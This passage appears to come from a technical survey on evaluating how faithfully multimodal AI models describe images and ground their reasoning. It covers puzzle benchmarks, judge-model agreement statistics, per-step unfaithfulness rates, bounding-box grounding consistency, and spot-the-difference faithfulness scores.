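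Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, kept the two stages further apart. They had a model describe each picture in an abstract puzzle without seeing the others, so the rule connecting the pictures could not influence the descriptions. They then added the descriptions to the puzzle and had a model solve it. This worked better than presenting the puzzle in one step. They also read the models' reasoning and classified each failure by its earliest mistake, which was a mistake of perception in about 80% of failures. But the second stage still included the original pictures, so the model could ignore the descriptions when it chose an answer.

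Each of these routes produces a failed description and a right answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed label doesn't prove the model misperceived the image, because the label grades the written description and doesn't directly measure the model's internal representation. Telling the routes apart requires testing whether the answer causally depends on the description, which other researchers have done by planting false descriptions.

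### How much the judge's mistakes could matter

The judge, GPT-5.2, may also have failed valid descriptions. To check, human annotators labelled all 1,045 descriptions (209 from each of the five models) by the same standard. They agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.86), which is much better agreement than the physicians reached on GPT-4V's image descriptions. The pooled figure is less reassuring for the newest models, because it includes LLaVA's descriptions, which nearly always failed and on which the humans and the judge agreed 97.1% of the time. If the humans failed the same share of each newer model's descriptions as the judge did, kappa would be about 0.75 for Opus 5 and 0.69 for Sol.

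Agreement was 93.8% for Opus 5 and 91.9% for Sol, or about 13 and 17 disputed descriptions. These numbers are large compared with the 30 and 32 descriptions that the judge failed. If the judge had wrongly failed a valid description in every dispute, and the model had answered all of those puzzles correctly, removing them would leave Opus 5 with 14 right answers on 17 misdescribed puzzles (82%) and Sol with 11 on 15 (73%).

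The opposite mistake, passing a bad description, could lower these shares more. If the judge had made that mistake in every disputed case, and all of those puzzles had wrong answers, the counts would become 27 of 43 for Opus 5 (63%) and 28 of 49 for Sol (57%). These are the lowest shares that any combination of the 13 and 17 corrections could give. So however the disputes are resolved, both models got most of their misdescribed puzzles right, at more than twice the rate of guessing.

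GPT-4o's result is much less certain. The judge rejected 16 of its descriptions, and the humans disagreed with the judge on about 16 labels, so correcting the labels could change "2 of 16" almost completely. GPT-4o's apparent lead in describing images is also uncertain, because it gave 14 more valid descriptions than Opus 5, which is about the number of disputed labels for either model.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, label the descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts. GPT-5.2 had drafted the references, so it might have favoured descriptions that resembled its own. The two models agreed on 97.4% of the labels and differed on about 27. The humans and GPT-5.2 differed on about 75, so the two models must have agreed with each other against the humans on at least 48 descriptions. A judge from another company can help detect a bias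 peculiar to GPT-5.2, but not one that both models share.

Even with perfect labels, the samples would be small. By the Wilson method, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues use for their main accuracy results, the 95% confidence intervals are 74% to 97% for Opus 5's 27 of 30, 72% to 95% for Sol's 28 of 32, and 3.5% to 36% for GPT-4o's 2 of 16. GPT-4o's interval includes the 25% expected from guessing. The data therefore support a large difference between the newest models and the two weak ones, but they don't show whether a failed description lowers the newest models' accuracy by a few points.

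### Wrong answers after valid descriptions

The reverse also happens. GPT-4o answered 18 of its 193 validly described puzzles wrongly (9%), Opus 5 missed 16 of 179 (9%), and Sol missed 21 of 177 (12%). These cases make up most of the newest models' remaining errors:

| Model | Wrong answers, of 209 | After a failed description | After a valid description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 153 | 141 | 12 |
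| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101 | 61 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 4 | 21 |

Some of the errors in the last column come from incomplete descriptions rather than faulty reasoning. A description can pass with a small omission, and the missing detail may be what distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones. Other errors are clearly failures of reasoning. On one odd-one-out puzzle, a model correctly identified every object but then sorted them by a scheme that could not single out any one of them.

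Earlier research found a much wider gap between describing and solving. *VOILA* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave models three pictures, such as groups of animals doing something, and asked what a fourth picture should contain to complete the analogy. A correct description had to get the subject, the number of subjects and the action right. GPT-4o described 79% of the images correctly but completed only 29% of the analogies in the simpler version, and 6% when some of the changes between pictures were distractions. People completed about 70% in either version.

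Yilmaz and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on the version with distractions, giving it the correct information at each stage. When given correct descriptions of the pictures, it identified the relations between them 97% of the time, up from 43%. But even when it was given the correct relations, it applied them correctly to the new picture only 17% of the time.

Small models can go wrong at an even simpler step. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether two objects in a photograph had the same colour or material. They also asked about each object separately and compared the two replies by a fixed rule. One model described a frisbee as white and a dress as red, yet answered the comparison wrongly. For 66.3% of the models' 1,679 wrong answers, the model's separate descriptions implied the right answer.

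The cause seems to be a preference for one kind of answer. Qwen3.5 was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed, but on only 25.6% of those that matched. Showing the models enlarged crops of the two objects raised average accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, so difficulty seeing the objects was not the main problem. DiagVRIQ puzzles require more than comparing two colours, and the newest models tested on them are far stronger, so the same preference may not explain their errors. Still, Wu and Latecki's experiment shows that an accurate description can leave a model's answer unchanged.

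### Supplying the verified description

If a false description leads a model to the wrong answer, a true one might correct it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this by adding the human-verified reference description to the prompt, along with the image and the question. They told the model that human annotators had written the description and that it was reliable. LLaVA then chose the right option in several puzzles where it had first given a false description and a wrong answer. Qwen still failed some puzzles because it applied the wrong rule to objects it had identified correctly.

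A switch from wrong to right shows that the added text influenced the answer, but not that the model's own false description caused the earlier mistake. Besides correcting a misreading, the reference turns a picture puzzle into a verbal one. Given the phrases "ice cube", "glass of water", "solid chocolate bar" and "melted chocolate in a bowl", a language model can solve the analogy without using the picture. When Yilmaz and colleagues replaced the pictures in their simpler analogies with text, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 22% to 49%.

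A wrong answer after the true description is equally hard to interpret. The model may be unable to work out the rule, or it may have ignored the text because the image was still in view. To measure the image's effect, Wu and Latecki gave seven of their models the descriptions those models had written and repeated the question, with and without the image. Accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points with the image in view and by 15.0 points without it. When a description disagreed with a model's first answer, the model followed the description 78.7% of the time with the image present and almost always without it. Repeating the DiagVRIQ test with the image removed would therefore give a cleaner measure of whether a model can solve a puzzle from a true description.

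An average gain can also hide answers that got worse. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), each model received an image with an unverified caption it had written itself. The captions helped with questions about the whole scene but turned many right answers about details into wrong ones. Filler text, captions of unrelated images and captions with shuffled words did not produce the same benefit, so the content of the captions mattered, not just their length. Even a verified description leaves things out, though, and a model told to trust it may rely less on the image.

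The test can reveal little about false descriptions in the newest models, because Opus 5 gave only three wrong answers after a failed description and Sol gave four. Any larger gain from the verified reference would have to come from puzzles the models had already described validly, or from changing the form of the problem.

### Giving o3 tools to inspect the image

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried to help o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, get more information from the picture. They gave it tools to crop, enlarge and rotate the image and to run Python code on it. On the natural puzzles, o3's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 82.7%.

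Better perception probably contributed to this gain. In the tool logs, o3 often cropped or enlarged small parts of an image before it answered. But the tools can also do part of the solving. In one puzzle, a compass turns by 90 degrees at each step. To find the next orientation, o3 made a rotated copy of the picture, compared it with the options, and answered correctly. The tool came close to performing the operation that the puzzle was meant to test. Using tools also gives the model more steps and more time. And since the experiment compares only final answers, it cannot show whether o3's descriptions became more accurate too.

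More inspection did not always help. On a matrix of black and white circles, o3 spent 352 seconds, made 13 crops and ran a circle-finding program eight times with different settings. It still miscounted the circles, missed the rule and chose the wrong option.

On another puzzle, the model had to predict the next picture in a series of log piles. It cropped the pictures and wrote down the counts as 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. It then wrote that they followed the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and picked the pile it identified as having eight logs. The answer was wrong, and the counts did not match the sequence.

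## Checking a chain of thought step by step with a judge model

In DiagVRIQ, the model describes the image before it starts on the puzzle, and a judge gives one verdict on the whole description. Most chains of thought alternate between describing the picture and drawing conclusions, so a grader has to pick out the perception steps before checking them. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) uses a judge model for both tasks. The method needs no human-written reference for each image, so it is cheap to run on thousands of chains, but the results depend entirely on how accurately the judge interprets the images.

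### Labelling each sentence

The judge receives the image, the question and the chain of thought, and treats each sentence as a step. It first writes a brief description of the image, then labels each step as perception or reasoning (inference). It also labels each perception step as faithful if the step accurately reflects the image, or unfaithful if the step misrepresents or contradicts it. The prompt includes an instruction not to evaluate the final answer.

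The Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) is the share of perception steps that fail:

UPR = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

In one of Uppaal and colleagues' examples, the question is which of two pictured solutions contains more solute. The model writes, in four sentences, that the number of particles has to be compared, that solution A has five, that solution B has four, and that A is therefore the answer. The annotation lists two perception steps, one of them unfaithful, so the UPR is 50%. The miscount need not change the answer. For example, if B really had three particles, A would still have more.

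The fourth sentence also relies on the counts, but it is a reasoning step, so the UPR excludes any false claim it contains about the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a method that handles such cases by listing the visual premises of every step and checking them against evidence from the image.

Uppaal and colleagues calculate the UPR over a whole dataset, which gives more weight to chains with many perception steps. If a second chain had eight perception steps, all faithful, the UPR for the two chains together would be 1/10, or 10%, although the average of their separate rates is 25%. The UPR doesn't count omissions, because the judge can only label sentences that the model wrote.

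### A low rate does not mean high accuracy

Uppaal and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters: ThinkLite-VL, OpenVLThinker, MM-Eureka and Ocean-R1. All four are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training in reasoning. The multiple-choice questions came from three benchmarks that mainly test perception. ThinkLite-VL had a UPR of 8.4% on MMVP (300 questions), 13.4% on the perception part of MMEvalPro (2,200 questions) and 22.0% on HallusionBench (1,000 questions).

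MMVP, the benchmark with the lowest UPR, was also the one where ThinkLite-VL answered worst, with 35.0% accuracy compared with 78.7% on MMEvalPro. Among the four models on MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the highest UPR (11.8%) and the highest accuracy (50.7%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest UPR (6.9%) and the lowest accuracy (30.7%). Four models are too few to show that models with more false descriptions answer better, but a low UPR doesn't guarantee good answers. A model can fill its chain with safe statements, such as "the image shows a butterfly", and never describe the detail the question is about.

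These rates cover all questions, so they don't show how many right answers came with a false perception step. Wang and Zang (*RPTS*, 2026) came closer to measuring that. They wrote 390 problems that combine pictures with text, and scored each reasoning step from 0 to 1. For steps that read something off a picture, the score reflects how closely the model's statement matches an annotated reference. When they stopped counting right answers whose average step score was below 0.5, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B's fell from 62% to 32%. Nearly half of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's right answers therefore had poor reasoning by this standard.

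The standard is lenient, however. Wang and Zang give the first level of reasoning a weight of 1 and multiply the weight by 0.9 at each later level. If a chain has four consecutive steps, and the first is completely false while the others score 1, its weighted average is (0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.71. A chain that starts by misreading the picture but reaches the right answer can therefore pass easily.

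### One false sentence or one faulty chain

A UPR of 8.4% isn't directly comparable to the 27% of GPT-4V's correct diagnoses that came with a flawed image description, because the UPR is measured per sentence, while the physicians graded each description as a whole. If a chain has three perception steps and each has an independent 8.4% chance of being unfaithful, the chain has a 23% chance of containing at least one unfaithful step.

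The gap widens as descriptions get longer. Suppose a description contains 20 statements, and each is independently right 97% of the time. The probability that all 20 are right is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The model is right in 97% of its statements, but only 54% of its descriptions are free of error. On the picture puzzles, only 12% of LLaVA-1.6's descriptions were valid. By the same calculation, about 90% of its statements could have been right if each description had contained 20 independent statements and a single false one had been enough to fail it.

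Errors tend to collect in the same chains, because a model that mistakes a dog for a fox will probably mention the fox again. Uppaal and colleagues had two people annotate 300 of ThinkLite-VL's chains, which averaged 5.7 sentences. The annotators found an average of a little over three perception steps per chain, of which 0.6 were unfaithful, or about 180 unfaithful steps in total. The UPR would be about 18% whether those steps were spread over 180 chains with one each (60% of the sample) or 60 chains with three each (20%).

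### How closely the judge agrees with people

Uppaal and colleagues used the same 300 chains to test four possible judges. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings due to real differences between chains rather than disagreement between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement on unfaithful steps | Agreement on perception steps |
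|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Uppaal and colleagues chose Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. It is clearly better at recognising a perception step than at deciding whether the step is true. Its agreement on unfaithful steps was 0.73 for questions from MathVista but 0.56 for those from ScienceQA, below the 0.6 they consider acceptable.

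Even 0.69 may overstate the agreement, because the raters reported only the number of perception steps and unfaithful steps in each chain. If the judge and a human each faulted one sentence, they counted as agreeing, even if they faulted different sentences. In its standard form, this version of the measure also ignores a constant difference between raters. A judge that found one more unfaithful step than the humans in every chain would get a perfect 1, yet it would raise the average number of unfaithful steps from 0.6 to 1.6 and more than double the UPR. The annotators were also co-authors of the paper, so they knew the method they were checking.

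Comparing labels sentence by sentence would be a stricter test. VisualProcessBench has human labels for 26,950 steps in 2,866 chains. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses it to test models that score reasoning steps.

### Choosing the one chain that fits the image

Human labels are expensive and sometimes disputed. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting errors themselves, so they know the correct verdict in advance.

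Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CoT*, showed models a photograph with four short chains of events, each of the form "A leads to B, which leads to C". Only one chain fits both the image and common sense. Each of the others has exactly one flaw, either contradicting the image or getting cause and effect wrong. For example, if a photograph shows a boy kicking a ball towards a window, a chain in which he throws the ball contradicts the image. A chain in which the window breaks and this makes him kick the ball matches the objects in the image but reverses cause and effect.

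People chose the right chain 88% of the time on the simpler image questions and 80% of the time on those that needed several steps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68% and 48%, and GPT-5 scored 64% and 45%. GPT-5 improved to 72% and 57% when it wrote out its reasoning first, which suggests that a judge model should reason in writing before it chooses. On the 2,100 video questions, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32%, while people scored 83%.

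Without the photograph, GPT-5 fell to 15% and 9%, so it couldn't have found the right chains from their wording alone. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four chains, and LLaVA-1.5 scored only 6% even with the photograph. Refusals, unreadable answers or a stricter scoring rule may have lowered the results, so the gap between models and people may partly reflect the format of the test.

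### Finding the first wrong step

Uppaal and colleagues' judge has a harder task than choosing among complete chains, because it must identify which sentence is wrong. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Bench*, tested this task with 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book. They had OpenAI's o3 turn each printed solution into numbered steps. They then picked a step at random, and o3 rewrote it to contain an error and changed all the later steps to match. In one puzzle about folded paper, o3 replaced the statement that two creases point in different directions with the claim that they are effectively parallel because they cross the same area of the paper.

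Each model had to identify the first wrong step in a chain of thought. Skywork-R1V3-38B did best, with 62.3%, then MiniCPM-V 4.5 with 58.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 57.0%. GPT-5 scored 52.6% and o3 47.9%, while the weakest of the 21 models scored 12.3%. On errors of visual and spatial perception, GPT-5 (54.2%) did much better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (42.4%) but worse than Skywork-R1V3-38B (62.5%).

Oddly, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-5 overall, perhaps partly because of how o3 wrote the errors. Several of the published examples are much longer than the steps they replace and contain phrases such as "it is evident that", so a model might find some errors by their style.

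GPT-5 was the best at solving the puzzles, averaging 39.6% across the six categories, while Skywork averaged 31.3%. Across all models, the rank correlation between solving puzzles and finding errors was 0.62, so better solvers were usually better checkers, but a developer could not safely choose a judge by its benchmark accuracy. When models named the wrong step, they often blamed a valid earlier step or an obvious later contradiction instead of the step that introduced the error.

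### Newer judges and the errors they miss

In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 1,997 chains of thought, each with one planted error. The models had to say whether the error was one of perception, knowledge, reasoning or understanding the question. Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. When the models could also answer "no error", Gemini's score fell to 61.4%.

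Every chain in this test contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often a judge would wrongly flag a chain that has none. False alarms can distort a UPR badly because most perception steps are true. Suppose 80 of 1,000 perception steps are false. A judge that catches 60 of them but also flags 46 of the 920 true steps (5%) would report a UPR of 10.6% instead of 8%, and 43% of the steps it flagged would be true.

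Judges also miss false statements that they can detect. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare a correct response with a copy in which only visual details had changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of the comparisons. In more than half of those failures, it gave the right answer when asked directly about the image. The judge seems to have given more weight to the response's fluent wording than to what it could see in the image. That may also be why having Claude 4 Sonnet describe the image first raised its agreement with humans on unfaithful steps only from 0.66 to 0.69. When it also had to justify each label, agreement fell to 0.65.

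A right final answer could make a false step even easier to overlook. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, test for this with 738 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair reach the right answer, but one contains a planted mistake in perception, logic or copying. They report that, across the whole benchmark, judges, including OpenAI's GPT models, are often insensitive to reasoning errors.

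The best results so far come from *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). Khanbayov and Kurban gave nine judge models a sound chain and a copy with one false visual claim, and recorded how often each judge scored the sound chain higher. Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 87% of the time. VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained to score reasoning steps, reached 85%, GPT-4o 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 50%. Ties counted as failures, so 50% does not mean Claude was guessing. The spread shows how much a measured error rate could depend on the choice of judge.

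Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether the judges' verdicts causally depend on the image. They edited each picture to make the false claim true, left the text unchanged, and checked whether the verdict changed. This test can make a judge look worse than it is. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught every planted error when shown the original pictures, so it was clearly using them, yet it never changed its verdict after an edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting both the error-detection result and the image-edit result.

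### Rewriting the unfaithful steps

Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge to repair chains while the model was writing them. A detector model reads the chain and returns the first unfaithful sentence, ignoring minor errors that don't matter to the question. The original model then receives the image, the question and the chain up to that point, with a note that the last sentence misdescribes the image. It rewrites only that sentence. If the detector still flags the sentence, the model tries again, up to three times in total. It then continues from the new sentence, and the detector checks the rest in the same way.

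ThinkLite-VL was poor at detecting its own errors, with an F1 score of 30.8 out of 100 for unfaithful steps. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful steps that were flagged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.8, so Uppaal and colleagues used it as the detector. However, the reference labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, so the 97.8 measures how closely two Claude models agree and doesn't establish that either is accurate.

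With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the repair had these effects:

| Model and benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
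| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |

The UPR fell by more than half in every case, but the procedure almost guarantees a large drop because the model rewrites a sentence until one Claude model accepts it, and a second Claude model with very similar judgements then grades the result. Human annotators checked only unrepaired chains, so any false statements that both Claude models accept would go undetected. Even by the detector's own standard, the model failed to fix 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps (40%) within three attempts.

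Accuracy rose in five of the six cases. The gain on HallusionBench is about 90 correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. The changes on MMVP are much smaller, ranging from 20 more correct answers for MM-Eureka to nine fewer for OpenVLThinker.

Another result casts doubt on whether more accurate descriptions alone caused the gains. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude as the detector on MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's UPR fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below the 35.0% it had scored without any repair. It answered 23 fewer of the 300 questions correctly than it had with Claude as the detector.

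The detector can also reveal the answer when it flags a sentence as wrong. If the question is whether a dog's eyes are open or closed, and the model writes that they are closed, flagging that sentence tells the model that they are open. The model can then correct both the sentence and the answer without reading the image any better. A higher score after repair may therefore come from Claude's perception rather than the model's own.

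### Checking the chain after it is finished

*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) leaves the original chain unchanged and adds evidence from the image. The model first writes its whole chain. A small classifier then selects the steps that need a visual check, and an object detector finds the relevant parts of the image. A vision-language model describes what those parts show, and the original model answers the question using its chain and the new descriptions.

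Yi and Shang report the largest gains over models that answered without writing any reasoning. Comparing CoRGI with the same models using an ordinary chain of thought better isolates the effect of the checking. In that comparison, CoRGI raised accuracy by 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points across three models and seven measures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, went from 57.2% to 61.2% on HallusionBench and from 47.3% to 48.7% on MMMU.

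The checker did not always need to find the right part of the image. On MMMU, Qwen still scored 48.4% when the checker described the whole image instead of selected regions, so most of the small gain came from having another description. But on a task that asks the model to choose the reason for a given answer, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 59.1%, slightly below the score without checking.

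Uppaal and colleagues' repair replaces the false sentence, and the model continues from the replacement. CoRGI leaves the false sentence in the chain and adds evidence that may contradict it, so the chain's UPR doesn't change. The final answer may improve, but Yi and Shang acknowledge that an early mistake can still mislead all the reasoning that follows it.

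## Comparing the reasoning with known locations and differences in the image

A judge model also has to read the image, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by recording visual facts in advance. One benchmark records where objects are in photographs, and another records the edits that turn a photograph into a slightly different copy.

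### Asking a model where it found the answer

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-GCoT, a dataset of 24,022 questions about 5,033 photographs. One question asks for the colour of the desktop figurine next to the computer mouse near the keyboard. The annotated reasoning locates the keyboard, the mouse and the figurine in turn, then gives the answer, "yellow".

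Each location is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. The dataset stores the box's left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the image. The figurine's box is 0.050, 0.420, 0.138, 0.407.

The objects and their relations come from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. Wu and colleagues linked the objects into chains and had a language model turn each chain into a question. They set aside 994 questions for testing and had people check them. Of these, 459 ask for an attribute such as colour, 206 ask whether a statement is true, and 329 ask what object is in a given place.

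Most existing models do not write a box at every step unless trained to, so Wu and colleagues asked 12 models only for an answer and one box around the object the answer was about. The scores for these models do not measure the intermediate steps.

### When a box counts as right

A model's box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so researchers measure how much the two overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

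IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

Suppose a model draws a box of the right size for the figurine but places it 5% of the image's width too far right. Each box has an area of 0.138 × 0.407 = 0.0562. They overlap in a strip 0.088 wide, with an area of 0.0358. The IoU is 0.0358 / (0.0562 + 0.0562 − 0.0358), or about 0.47.

Wu and colleagues count a box as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is above 0.5, so this one fails. The same shift would leave the keyboard's box, which is 0.460 wide, with an IoU of 0.80, so it would pass. The test is therefore much stricter for small objects. A box that surrounds the whole figurine also fails if it has more than twice the area of the annotated box.

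Grounding accuracy is the share of questions with a right box. Answer-grounding consistency combines the boxes with the answers:

consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

For example, if a model gets 70 answers and 60 boxes right on 100 questions, and both right on 50, its consistency is 50 / (50 + 20 + 10) = 62.5%. This calculation leaves out the 20 questions where both the answer and the box are wrong. If a right box counts as a valid description, the rate of valid descriptions among right answers is 50 / 70, or about 71%.

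### Right answers with wrong boxes

Wu and colleagues first asked each model for its answer and then for the box. Answer accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 75.7%, while consistency ranged from 0% to 56.8%. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many right answers came with a wrong box:

| Model | Right answers, of 994 | Right answers with a wrong box | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
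| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 678 | 609 (90%) | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 735 | 619 (84%) | 15.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 627 | 324 (52%) | 37.8% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 640 | 306 (48%) | 42.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 612 | 341 (56%) | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 695 | 305 (44%) | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 709 | 208 (29%) | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | about 731 | about 405 (55%) | 39.0% |

Consistency rose with model size in the two LLaVA families, but the largest InternVL and Qwen models were less consistent than the next size down.

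However, the order of the prompt matters more than model size. When Wu and colleagues asked for the box before the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 75.4% of the boxes right, up from 39.6% and the best result of all 12 models. Its answer accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.6%. On questions about whether a statement is true, it scored 23.3%, though guessing would give about 50%. It probably often wrote the box and gave no usable answer, since misreading the photographs can't explain a score that far below chance. So the largest Qwen model could find the objects, and its low consistency partly reflects how it handles an unfamiliar output format.

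### Poor coordinates or poor sight

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly but produced no correct bounding boxes. It probably located the object it was describing at least some of the time but could not write usable coordinates.

Low grounding accuracy also limits consistency automatically. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 70.0% of its answers right but only 9.8% of its boxes, so its consistency could not have been much above 9.8 / 70.0, or 14%, even if every right box had come with a right answer. Its actual consistency of 10.1% therefore adds little information beyond the box score.

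Training on MM-GCoT improved the models' boxes far more than their answers. Wu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, replacing some of its usual training examples with the same number from MM-GCoT. The 7B model's grounding accuracy rose from 9.8% to 63.3% and its consistency from 10.1% to 58.1%, while its answer accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.5%. The share of its right answers that came with a wrong box fell from 90% to 31%. The 13B model's grounding accuracy rose from 12.7% to 67.1% and its answer accuracy from 70.6% to 76.4%.

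Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better visual understanding. But the original models may already have been able to find many of the objects without having learned to write down where they were. This explanation fits the small change in the answers at least as well. The training also included thousands of questions built in the same way as the test. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* presents MM-GCoT as a benchmark and no longer mentions training. According to Papernotes' summary of that version, the test now has 1,200 questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's consistency is almost unchanged at 56.3%.

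Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found in *iVGR* that models often did worse when they had to include object boxes in their reasoning than when they reasoned in ordinary text. In medical imaging, *S-Chain* (2025) reports that models trained with box coordinates as text gave little attention to the coordinates. Marking the regions on the image itself tied the reasoning more closely to the evidence.

### A right box and the wrong reason

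When a model writes its answer before the bounding box, the box can't have influenced the answer. The model may have answered from prior knowledge, then searched the photograph for an object that fits. *Answer with Evidence* (2026), a paper on traffic scenes, describes many models' boxes as largely independent of their answers.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results allow a rough check. If it used the region it later marked, it should have drawn the right box more often when its answer was right. These are the rates implied by its published scores:

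| Type of question | Right box when the answer was right | Right box when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What object is it? | 149 of 190 (78%) | 62 of 139 (45%) |
| What attribute does it have? | 251 of 338 (74%) | 82 of 121 (68%) |
| Is the statement true? | 101 of 181 (56%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

When the model has to name an object, it is clearly more likely to answer correctly if its box is also correct. For attributes and true-or-false statements, the accuracy of the box and the accuracy of the answer are nearly unrelated. A model can locate a plate correctly and still get its colour wrong, or confirm a true statement without finding the object. As with the picture puzzles, even the strong link for object names may exist only because clearer images make both locating and naming easier.

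Even when the prompt asked for the box first, InternVL2.5 drew it around the wrong thing in some of Wu and colleagues' examples but still gave the right answer.

A stronger test changes the evidence and measures how the probability of each possible answer changes. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a photograph in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the boy's umbrella should make "blue" more probable when the question is about him. If the question and the close-up both switch to the woman, "red" should gain about as much. With a standard way of combining the evidence, the new answer gained on average about half as much (0.512) as the old one had. A method that tracked which object each observation came from raised this ratio to 0.651. A model can therefore identify an umbrella's colour correctly and still treat it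 as evidence for the wrong answer.

Other researchers have tried to build the connection into training. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained models on altered images and rewarded both correct answers and consistent choices of evidence. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) describes rewards for boxes that overlap the annotated ones and for reasoning that logically leads to the answer. A model could still earn the second reward by writing reasoning to fit an answer it had already chosen.

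### Finding known differences between two pictures

A box shows where an object is, but not whether the model describes it correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions with 3,000 spot-the-difference puzzles. To make the image pairs, a model chose objects in everyday photographs to recolour, remove or move. An image-editing program made the changes, and people checked the results. Of the pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five.

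In one pair with three differences, a yellow surfboard has turned cyan, a blue one has turned yellow, and a bottle has disappeared from the background. Prior knowledge is little help here, because nothing about a beach suggests which surfboards have changed color.

On the pairs with several differences, Lv and colleagues first asked each model how many there were. They then repeated the model's own number back to it, as in "There are two differences in the picture. Can you find them?" GPT-4o compared every difference the model listed with the known edits. The faithfulness score is the share of listed differences that match a real one:

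faithfulness = listed differences that match a known edit / all listed differences

If a model reports the cyan surfboard and a missing person, its score is 1/2. The score ignores omissions, so leaving out the other surfboard and the bottle does not affect it.

GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model from 2025, scored 92.5% on difference sensitivity, a measure of global perception, but only 58.3% on faithfulness. About 42% of the differences it listed matched no known edit. Both scores were the highest of the 12 models tested. GPT-4o scored 82.0% on difference sensitivity and 39.3% on faithfulness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.7% and 40.4%. Lv and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign that a model can detect a change and still describe it falsely.

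What the 92.5% measures is not entirely clear. The main text describes difference sensitivity as success in noticing that the pictures differ at all, while the appendix defines it by how close the model's count is to the true number. For a pair with m differences, of which the model reports n, the appendix gives:

difference sensitivity = max(0, 1 − |n − m| / m)

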